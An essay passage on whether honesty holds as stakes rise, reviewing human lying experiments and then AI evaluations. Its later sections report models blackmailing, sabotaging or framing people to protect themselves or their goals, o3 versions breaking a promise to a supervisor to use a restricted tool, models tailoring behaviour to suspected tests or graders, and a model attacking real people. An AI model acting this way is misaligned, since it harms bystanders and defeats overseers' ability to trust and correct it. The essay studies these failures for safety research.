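Lying depended on both the liar's gain and the receiver's loss. When the liar stood to gain $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 cut lying by about half. Also raising the gain to $10 then tripled lying from that lower level. Raising both amounts tenfold therefore increased lying from 36 to 52 percent, a smaller rise that is only about twice its standard error. An experimenter who raises both amounts together sees only this combined effect.

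The dictators in the last column sent no message, so their choices show how many people wanted option B. Dividing the share of senders who lied by that figure suggests that about 55 percent of those people would lie for B in the first version, 40 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third. Hurkens and Kartik argued in 2009 that chance could explain these differences. They suggested that about half of the people who want B will lie for it, and that changing the amounts mainly changes how many people want it. Le Maux and colleagues warn that deception games don't separate reluctance to lie from preferences about who gets what. This may be why Gerlach and colleagues found that higher payments increased lying in sender-receiver games but not in die rolls.

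Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, had 28 senders each make a long series of choices in a brain scanner, varying the sender's gain and the receiver's loss from choice to choice. Two extra options paid nothing, so a receiver who ignored the message would probably earn nothing, and senders had little reason to tell the truth in the hope of being disbelieved. On average, the sender's gain encouraged lying about as strongly as the receiver's loss discouraged it. For most senders, the effect of one amount did not depend on the size of the other.

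If each extra dollar of gain to the sender makes a lie 2 percentage points more likely and each extra dollar of harm to the receiver makes it 2 points less likely, raising both by $10 leaves lying unchanged, even though the sender cares about both. The weight people gave to each also varied widely, and some senders hardly considered the receiver's loss. Raising both amounts would tempt those senders and could deter others.

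### Half a year's income in Bangladesh

Leibbrandt and colleagues ran the game for far larger sums in 18 villages near Dhaka. They invited one adult from every nth household, and every invited household sent someone, so the 428 participants represent their villages better than student volunteers represent a country. Senders sat in one village and receivers in another, and the experimenters relayed the messages by mobile phone. Option 1 split the pot equally, while option 2 favoured the sender.

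| Pot | Option 2 (sender, receiver) | Senders | True messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 taka | 60, 40 | 31 | 71% |
| 100 taka | 90, 10 | 30 | 80% |
| 100 taka | 100, 0 | 30 | 47% |
| 10,000 taka | 9,000, 1,000 | 15 | 60% |
| 10,000 taka | 10,000, 0 | 15 | 33% |

With these results combined, the share of true messages fell from 66 to 47 percent. Leibbrandt and colleagues put the small pot at a good day's income per person and the large one at six months', dividing household income by an average of 4.7 members. The average household earned 7,760 taka a month, so the large pot was about five and a half weeks of household income, and a successful lie gained the sender 16 to 20 days of it. That is still far more than anyone could gain in the San Diego mind games.

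The evidence for the fall is weaker than it first appears. The p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. A simple 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 40. The small-pot average also includes the 60–40 split, which nobody played for the large pot. Without that split, the fall is 17 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. When identical splits are compared, the fall is 20 points for 90–10 (p = 0.08) and 13 points for 100–0 (p = 0.2).

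The high-stakes senders also included more men, 53 percent compared with 33 percent, and men were about 24 percentage points less likely to tell the truth. That imbalance could account for about 5 points of the fall in truth-telling.

Regressions that allow for such differences, and for differences between villages, estimate a highly significant fall of at least 33 points. However, everyone in a session played for the same stakes, and only four sessions used the large pot. With so few sessions, standard errors that allow for similarities within sessions tend to be too small. Here they are 4 to 8 points, while the simple comparison's is about 10. Honesty probably fell, since it was lower at the high stake for both splits, but the experiment gives only a vague idea of how much.

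A much smaller change in the payoffs had a larger effect. With the small pot, changing option 2 from 90–10 to 100–0 raised the gain from a lie by only 10 taka, yet the share of true messages fell by 33 percentage points. The change also left a deceived receiver with nothing, which should have discouraged lying if senders cared mainly about harming the receiver.

Even so, the villagers were about as honest with the large pot at stake as people elsewhere have been with a few dollars at stake. Leibbrandt and colleagues list earlier sender-receiver experiments in which between 41 and 83 percent of messages were true.

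### What the senders expected

A lie pays only if the receiver believes it. If a share q of receivers follow the advice and a successful lie gains g, a false message earns the sender g with probability q. A true message earns the same amount with probability 1 − q, when the receiver distrusts it and picks the wrong option. The average advantage of lying is therefore

q × g − (1 − q) × g = (2q − 1) × g.

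Senders playing for the large pot expected about 72 percent of receivers to follow their advice. Based on the separate estimates for each split, senders could expect to gain about 1,600 taka by lying when they faced the 90–10 split and 2,300 when they faced the 100–0 split, or about 1 to 1.4 months' income per head. But only 13 of the 30 receivers followed the advice, and at that rate a true message would have earned the sender 500 to 700 taka more than a lie.

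Some true messages may have been bluffs, sent in the expectation that receivers would not follow them. Leibbrandt and colleagues therefore separated truthful senders who expected most receivers to follow their message from those who expected at most half to do so. The first group, who gave up money they expected to gain by lying, fell from 47 percent of senders with the small pot to 30 percent with the large one. The second group's share hardly changed. The 30 percent figure represents nine of 30 senders, with a 95 percent interval of about 15 to 49 percent. Senders stated their expectations after choosing a message, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

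In another version, which used only the small pot, 93 senders could also stay silent, and 18 percent did. Silence can give a sender a better chance of the money than telling the truth, without requiring a lie. A silent sender leaves the receiver to guess and so wins the money half the time, while a truthful sender who expects two-thirds of receivers to follow the advice can expect to win it only a third of the time.

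When senders could also stay silent, true messages fell from 66 to 47 percent, while false ones stayed at 34 percent. Leibbrandt and colleagues infer that many truthful senders had cared more about not lying than about informing the receiver. This is less clear when the splits are considered separately. For 100–0, false messages fell from 53 to 26 percent, so silence seems to have replaced lies. For the other two splits, false messages became somewhat more common. Offering silence at the high stake would have been more informative, because senders could then have pursued a large sum without lying.

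### Wallets with more money in them

Some players may see a false message as part of the game, but few people would see keeping a stranger's wallet that way. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. For each wallet, an assistant walked into a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, told an employee they had found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent card cases holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for purchasing power.

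Employees emailed the owner to report 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and was not significantly lower in any country. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the American results.

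| Money in the wallet | Reported (three countries) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists correctly predicted that reporting would rise with the amount of money. The public expected self-interest to grow and concern for the owner to fade, and gave little weight to the possibility that employees would feel like thieves.

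Comparing the $13.45 and $94.15 wallets tests the effect of stakes better than comparing either with an empty wallet, because an employee who ignores an empty wallet gains only a little time and may be lazy rather than dishonest. The reporting rate was 11 percentage points higher for the $94.15 wallets, so the larger temptation coincided with more honesty.

Cohn and colleagues checked several less flattering explanations for the effect of the money. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in American lost-property laws did not explain it. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash. People surveyed about imaginary wallets did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money. The checks are less conclusive about the risk of being fired. The recipients were at work, and a clerk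 might lose their job if their employer discovered the theft of $94, so some of the honesty could be strategic.

Cohn and colleagues favor an explanation that combines concern for the owner with an aversion to seeing oneself as a thief. They tested the first part by removing the key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to anyone else. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. The only evidence for the second part was a survey in which people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money. Their answers fit the idea that people cheat only as far as they can excuse it to themselves, but a survey about hypothetical wallets is weaker evidence than the experiment.

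### Whether an email measures honesty

Employees in China reported the fewest wallets of any country, which led to a dispute about whether an email is a fair measure of honesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment there and also tried to recover the wallets. Only 27.4 percent of owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8 percent of the wallets, according to *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* on the Chinese news portal 网易. Many employees had evidently kept a wallet safe without emailing anyone.

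Yang and colleagues attributed this to collectivism, because they recovered more wallets in provinces that scored higher on it. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, traced that result to a statistical error. The regression already had a separate term for each city, which left no independent variation for collectivism to explain. None of the 4,400 corrected versions they ran showed a significant link.

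The dispute casts serious doubt on rankings of countries by email rate, but it matters less for the effect of money. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that the Chinese replication also found more emails for wallets with money. The replication found the opposite when it counted only wallets returned with nothing missing, but Tannenbaum and colleagues object that cash can go missing only from a wallet that held some. In simulations where employees were equally honest in both groups, this measure made the wallets with money look worse 96 percent of the time.

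Comparing wallets that held cash with empty ones cannot show whether people become less honest when money is at stake. Employees do seem to have taken cash from about a tenth of the recovered wallets that originally held it, but an empty wallet gave them no money to take. Comparing how often a small and a large sum were returned in full would avoid this problem, but the replication used only one sum.

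Suspicion may also contribute to the effect of money in China. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, asked 1,052 people about imaginary wallets. Respondents were more inclined to suspect a scam when the wallet was empty than when it held a large sum. In a separate field experiment with empty wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, finders could contact the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and 59 percent did. The design differed too much to compare this rate directly with the earlier email rates, but the result is further evidence that a low email rate can reflect how people communicate.

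### Change for a bicycle taxi

Someone who finds a wallet has to make an effort to return it. In *Social Distance in Deceptive Behavior*, Heymann and Rey Biel (2018) studied bicycle-taxi drivers in Malawi who could steal a passenger's change by not coming back with it. Passengers working for the researchers took 402 rides and paid with a note of 500 or 2,000 kwacha. A ride cost a little under 200 kwacha, so the change came to about 300 or 1,800. The larger amount was probably worth a day or two of a driver's income. If the driver had no change, the passenger asked him to fetch some and waited ten minutes.

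Only three drivers kept the money, and all three had received the larger note. If the size of the note made no difference, this would happen about one time in eight. Heymann and Rey Biel found no significant effect of stakes, but with so few thefts they had little chance of detecting one. Still, three thefts in 198 rides with the larger note are compatible with a true rate of at most about 4 percent.

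Drivers also had the opportunity to steal on fewer than the full 402 rides, because some already had change with them. Passengers recorded guesses for only 197 rides about whether the driver would return. Drivers belonged to a particular taxi station and took turns there, so a cheated passenger would have known where to complain. The drivers' honesty may therefore partly reflect strategic cooperation.

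The same drivers were less honest about fares. They overcharged on roughly three rides in ten, and they charged a white passenger about 10 percent more than Malawian ones. Many people who will not run off with a day's pay apparently see little wrong with adding a few kwacha to the price. How someone comes to hold the money may matter too. The Malawian passengers had entrusted the driver with their money, but in an Israeli study that Heymann and Rey Biel cite, restaurant customers received too much change by mistake, and 66 percent kept it.

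### How harm can outweigh temptation

Concern for the victim alone cannot explain why people would become more honest as the sum grows. Most people care more about gaining a dollar than about a stranger losing one, so each extra dollar in a wallet should still make keeping it more attractive. For honesty to increase, the discomfort of being a thief must also grow with the sum, by enough to outweigh that attraction.

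Suppose a finder minds the owner's loss at 30 cents per dollar and feels guilt worth 90 cents for every dollar kept, up to a limit of $500. The key is worth $10 to the owner, and writing an email takes $5 worth of effort. The net benefit of reporting the wallet is then

0.3 × (money + 10) + guilt − money − 5.

| Money in the wallet | Net benefit of reporting it | What the finder does |
|---|---|---|
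| $0 | −$2 | Ignores it |
| $20 | +$2 | Reports it |
| $100 | +$18 | Reports it |
| $1,000 | −$202 | Keeps it |

Up to about $556, each extra dollar in the wallet adds $1 of temptation to keep the money and $1.20 of reasons to return it, so the finder becomes more honest as the sum grows. Beyond that point guilt stops growing, and the finder keeps any sum above about $711. An otherwise identical finder whose guilt had no limit would return even a million dollars. The two finders behave the same way at every amount that Cohn and colleagues tested.

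The largest of those amounts, $94.15, is about 13 hours' pay at the American federal minimum wage. It would be a windfall for most bank clerks and hotel receptionists, but it would not clear a serious debt or let anyone stop working for a few months. The wallet experiment shows that dishonesty need not increase as sums grow from trivial to noticeable, but it did not test sums large enough to change the finder's life.

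The large pot in Bangladesh came closer to such a sum, and honesty probably fell there. But a wallet's owner loses their own money and knows it is gone, whereas the Bangladeshi receivers missed out on a windfall and could not tell they had been deceived, because they never saw the other option's payoffs. In the Bangladeshi dictator games, villagers were also more reluctant to take a large sum from someone else than to keep one that was theirs to share. People might therefore return a wallet holding several months' income more often than the Bangladeshi messages suggest.

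## What the human evidence implies for trained AI systems

Developers of AI systems face much the same problem as experimenters who can afford only small prizes. A language model may tell the truth in thousands of low-stakes tests, but its developer wants to know whether it will still do so when a lie would gain far more. This matters because companies now let these models work through long tasks with little supervision.

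The human experiments can support either hope or doubt that trained AI systems will keep behaving well as stakes grow. The case for hope is that training can make honesty an internalised norm, and many people's norms have survived higher stakes. Others could argue that a model behaves well because its tests have low stakes and somebody is watching. The size of the prize did not seem to affect how people in San Diego reported die rolls, but they lied more for larger prizes in the mind game, where nobody could prove a lie.

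### Teaching a model a norm

Unlike experimenters, who have to take participants as they find them, developers can shape a model. If some people would never lie, however high the stakes, like Koford and Penno's ethical type, a developer might hope to build a model that behaves the same way.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic tried to train its Claude models to behave better. In the tests, a model works as an agent in a fictional organisation and can protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of runs. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of extra training, with the amount of training given in millions of tokens (word fragments).

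| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of declining in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone changed the model's behaviour little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons changed it much more. Training on advice to users about their own dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of examples, with less than 1/28 of the material, even though the model had no decision of its own to make. This would be expected if the model had learned something like a principle and not just a list of forbidden acts.

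It is weaker evidence that the model holds the principle as its own. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. People sometimes behave differently in a role, but few would become more willing to sabotage research because they were called by another name.

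Good behaviour in training is also compatible with more than one norm. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about the values they should hold, followed by identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, and a developer could not have predicted which from the examples alone.

Another worry is that a model's honesty is a reflex that disappears once the model reasons about what it could gain by lying. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) addresses this with dilemmas such as whether the model should correct colleagues who credit it with a teammate's work. It compares the answers models give immediately with those they give after reasoning, and reports that reasoning leads to honesty. But the model loses nothing by giving the teammate credit in a written dilemma, so these answers resemble those of people who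 call honesty priceless in a questionnaire.

Even if training does instil a norm, the human evidence is not enough to show that the norm will hold at higher stakes, because usually only some people stayed honest when the stakes rose. In Bangladesh, about half of senders still told the truth when a lie could earn them weeks of household income. A developer cannot tell from this result whether a particular model resembles the villagers who told the truth or the ones who lied.

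Whether the human pattern carries over to models also depends on why people keep to these norms as stakes grow. If people return fuller wallets more often because theft feels worse as the sum grows, a model would need something that plays the same part as guilt to behave the same way. Models learn from human writing, which treats stealing a million dollars as worse than stealing one dollar. They may therefore reproduce that judgment when they write about theft, but this does not establish that it would restrain them when they could gain by stealing.

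### Honesty that follows the reward

AI systems provide better evidence for the doubtful argument. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do what its grader rewards instead of what its developer intended, although the two look the same when the grader rewards honesty.

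Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents stated that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. They later found that they could not finish the task without it, and had to choose whether to break the promise.

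Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this procedure to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. It reports the share of runs in which each version broke its promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
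|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When honesty was rewarded, the earlier version broke 24 percent of its promises and the later version broke 9 percent. An examiner who tested only that condition would have thought the later version more honest, although its honesty depended far more on the reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading honesty, and that it could start breaking them if the oversight changed.

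The dependence on reward also appears in trivial tasks. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

The method also passed two checks on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of another model, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

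The documents in this experiment changed which behaviour earned a reward but not how much it earned, so the experiment does not show how a larger reward would affect honesty. It resembles a human experiment that compares paying people to lie with paying them to tell the truth. Testing the effect of stakes would require comparing a small payment for lying with a large one. The tested versions were also not finished products, and safety training might have made their honesty depend less on the grader. The experiment does establish that apparent norm-following in one condition can be the result of calculation, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen that calculation.

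### Models that suspect a test

In a language model, the nearest counterpart to exposure concern is the suspicion that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks this along with other properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

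In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

A model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, just as a participant who wonders about a hidden camera might have told the truth anyway. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Investigators examine a model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores how far suspecting a test shaped what the model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of audit transcripts scored high enough to link the suspicion to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three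 other recent models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Without an estimate of how often suspicion prevents misbehaviour, an audit could greatly understate a model's misbehaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 percent of transcripts, and suspicion shaped a choice in another 43 percent. If suspicion prevented misbehaviour in just one in ten of those other transcripts, the model would misbehave in about 5.3 percent of similar situations where it suspected nothing.

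Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, which has no clear parallel in the human experiments. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

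This looks more like the excuses that may have encouraged lying in the mind game than like concern about exposure, because the model can conclude that no real person will suffer. A person who suspects an observer has a reason to behave well, but a model that suspects a simulation may have either that reason or a reason to think that nothing it does matters. If a model suspects a test, a good result could therefore overstate its honesty, and a bad result could overstate its dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat a bad result as important evidence.

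### A sum named in a prompt

Unlike an experimenter with human participants, a researcher testing a language model can raise the stakes a thousandfold by changing the numbers in the prompt. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes a design that multiplies the amounts in a series of 25 decisions by 10, 100 and 1,000. The model answers under instructions to act as a human decision maker. Nobody pays the model, so its answers are at best predictions of how a person would behave, and people behave differently when the money is imaginary.

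A promise of money does not seem to affect models as it does people. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compares models' accuracy on a range of tasks with and without a promised payment, and repeats the comparison after telling the models to respond as humans. A model that did better with the promise on one task often did worse on another, with no discernible pattern. *Artificial Effort* concludes that language promising payment is "inert" when the participant is a language model. Effort may be a poor guide to honesty, however, because a model that already answers as well as it can cannot become more accurate in response to a payment, but could still choose to lie.

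In games, the size of the payoffs in a prompt does seem to affect whether models cooperate, according to the title of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes such an experiment. Pairs of models play a prisoner's dilemma in English or Vietnamese, with neutral labels for the two options, and the researchers multiply every payoff by the same number. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024.

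A model's response to such a change is hard to interpret. Suppose that betraying a cooperative partner pays $5 and cooperating pays $3. After a tenfold increase, betrayal pays $50 and cooperation $30, so a player who only maximises the total has the same best choice as before. A person might still choose differently, because an extra $20 buys more than an extra $2. A model can't spend either sum, so if its choices change, it may be repeating how people write about large and small amounts. The models also played ten rounds and could see every earlier move, so their cooperation could have been strategic.

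*Read, Then Shade?* (2026) offers a way to test whether a stated payment works as a temptation or as an instruction. Models that can process images advise a receiver by reporting a position, and the prompt describes a payoff for reporting a different one. In some versions, the researchers replace the payoff with a third party's goal. If a model misreports as readily for that goal as for its own supposed payment, the payment probably works only as an instruction. The study uses simulated payments and makes no claims about the models' intentions.

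A stake would tempt a model only if it were something that training had led the model to pursue. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that some unintended motivations in AI systems may take few resources to satisfy, and names reward-seeking as the most notable candidate. Reward from a grader may therefore be a better counterpart to the money offered to people than any sum offered to the model. Even so, no reward would be equivalent to a month's income, because a model has no living costs to measure it against. A villager's stake is large because it would cover months of food and rent.

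Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy such motivations as long as they don't catch the model doing anything dangerous. A model that behaved well to meet this condition would be cooperating strategically, and developers could learn little from its behavior about whether it also had a norm of behaving well.

### Dishonesty on a user's behalf

When a language model lies about a die roll, the money often goes to someone else. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues let people have a machine report their die rolls, and paid them more for higher reports. About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent asked for honesty when they could set the machine a general goal ranging from accuracy to profit.

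This part of the experiment concerns the people, since the machine in that version had no opportunity to object. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state a false number, which makes it easier to lie and still think well of oneself.

In other versions, people had a language model or another person do the reporting and wrote the instructions in ordinary language. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Warnings written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

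These models had nothing to gain from the false reports, so their compliance shows that they obey a dishonest user, not that they would lie for their own benefit. A model that refuses every dishonest request could still deceive people when a lie served a goal it had acquired in training, and a model that complies might never lie for such a goal. Higher stakes for the user would change a model's behaviour only if the model took into account how much the user stood to gain.

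Many of the human agents refused to lie for someone else, which suggests that they were themselves averse to lying. A model that lies when instructed to may have no such aversion, or its training may have ranked following instructions above it. In either case, a developer who wants a model with an internalised norm of honesty would have to train it to refuse some instructions from the people it works for.

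### Temptations missing from training

People meet real temptations throughout their lives, and by adulthood some have learned how they respond to a few of them, but a model in training rarely faces one. Joe Carlsmith calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI system a real chance to act against its developers and succeed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) frames the problem as one where the system's motives have to prevent such behaviour even in these situations. Developers can hardly let a system practise on them, because a failure would do real damage.

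People who test AI systems use fictional dilemmas instead of real ones, so they face the same problem as an experimenter who extrapolates from stakes of $50 to stakes of a year's income. They must rely on a model's conduct in fictional cases to predict its conduct in real ones, where more is at stake and the circumstances differ.

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that this prediction can fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on scenarios like those in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. In the experiments with Sonnet 4, training directly on similar scenarios improved the test score but not the results of a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much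 rarer in general.

Training on advice and principles carried over better, but only to other tests. Kutasov and colleagues concede that a score of zero does not guarantee the same result in situations the tests don't cover. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader if its other training encouraged that. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, he says that alignment training (training in good conduct) often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

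Researchers at OpenAI describe earlier experiments in which models learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, then deceived people and gave harmful advice in unrelated settings. They ask whether good traits learned in training can spread in the same way. If so, small, harmless tests of honesty might be enough to teach a norm that also holds for large temptations. But a model that learns to lie for small rewards in a few flawed training tasks may lie more widely if bad conduct spreads more easily than good conduct.

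### One breaking point for every copy

In most of the human experiments, some people gave in at low stakes and others held out. Because people differ in this way, an experimenter who sees lying rise from 20 percent at $1 to 40 percent at $50 can guess that it will rise further at $500. Copies of a single model share the same training, so they may all hold out up to some point and all give in beyond it. Tests below that point would show no increase in lying to warn the experimenter.

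The difference matters most to an organisation that relies on many workers at once. Suppose a temptation has a 1 percent chance of corrupting any given clerk, independently of the others, and a 1 percent chance of exceeding a given model's breaking point.

| | 1,000 clerks | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number who give in | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody gives in | about 0.004% | 99% |
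| Chance that everybody gives in | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that two who must both approve a payment are both corrupt | 0.01% | 1% |

Both columns have the same average, but requiring two clerks to approve every payment makes fraud a hundred times less likely. The same requirement has no effect when the approvers are two copies of one model. Human institutions rely heavily on such rules. An organisation that replaced its clerks with copies of one model would lose this protection even if the model were as honest as the average clerk.

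The example is exaggerated, since copies do not behave identically. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87 percent of runs, although every run used the same model. The copies share a set of probabilities, which a larger temptation may shift gradually. If each copy gave in half the time, independently of the others, any two would both do so a quarter of the time. But copies working on the same task also receive much the same information, so their failures are likely to coincide more often than that.

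Researchers can test one AI model at every level of reward and trace how its behaviour changes, which has rarely been done with people. Each run can start with no memory of the others, so a large reward in one run cannot make the reward in a later run look trivial. Researchers can also repeat the test thousands of times, but the results describe only that model, and its successor may become less honest or less willing to reciprocate at a different level of reward.

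People can also take too much reassurance from a large number of clean runs. If a model behaves honestly in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of dishonesty in that situation could still be about 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would lie about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks.

### A mind game for a language model

The contrast between the die roll and the mind game is the human result most relevant to choosing between hope and doubt about trained AI systems. An AI version of the mind game would ask a model to think of a number from one to six without writing it down, then show it a die roll and ask whether the two matched. The model would earn a reward for saying "yes", and the size of the reward would vary. An honest model would say "yes" one time in six, even if it had a favourite number, because the roll is random.

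The first difficulty is that a language model told to think of a number may not settle on one before it sees the roll, because it produces text piece by piece. If it hasn't, a "yes" is neither true nor clearly a lie. Some people in the human game may not have settled on a number either, but most could have if they had tried.

Another difficulty is that researchers may be able to check which number a model had in mind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model treated the situation as a test without saying so. A method like this might identify individual lies, which no human experimenter could do, but the model's thought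 would then no longer be private. The human game works because participants can see for themselves that nobody could ever prove they lied. A researcher could tell a model the same thing, but it might be false, and the model might have learned that from published research.

Paying a model is also harder than paying a person. A participant who wins $50 by lying leaves the laboratory much the same person, but rewarding a model for lying through reinforcement learning trains it to lie, which changes the disposition the experiment was meant to measure. If researchers only offer a sum in the prompt, the model gains nothing.

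The method of Højmark and colleagues could avoid part of this, because the invented documents change what the model expects graders to reward without rewarding any lie. An experiment might use four sets of documents, each describing either a small or a large reward for reporting a match, and graders who either can or cannot check the number. If lying rose with the reward only when graders could not check, the model's restraint would resemble that of the people in San Diego. If the rate of lying were the same in all four conditions, the case for a norm would be stronger, provided the model had believed the documents and cared about the reward.

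Researchers could easily do 2,000 runs in each of the four conditions, which would give the comparison a standard error of at most about 2 points, against about 8 in San Diego. But each condition needs its own trained copy of the model, and training may alter a copy in accidental ways that more runs cannot average out. The researchers would have to train several copies for each condition and compare the groups.

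Even then, a model that considers in almost every run whether it is being tested might treat the whole game as a test. A die roll with a reward for a match is an obvious experiment, and recent models have presumably read about the human versions. Researchers could disguise the choice as ordinary work, for example by asking an agent to report something that only it had observed. But the more realistic the work and the larger the temptation, the closer they would come to one of Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, where a dishonest model could do real harm.
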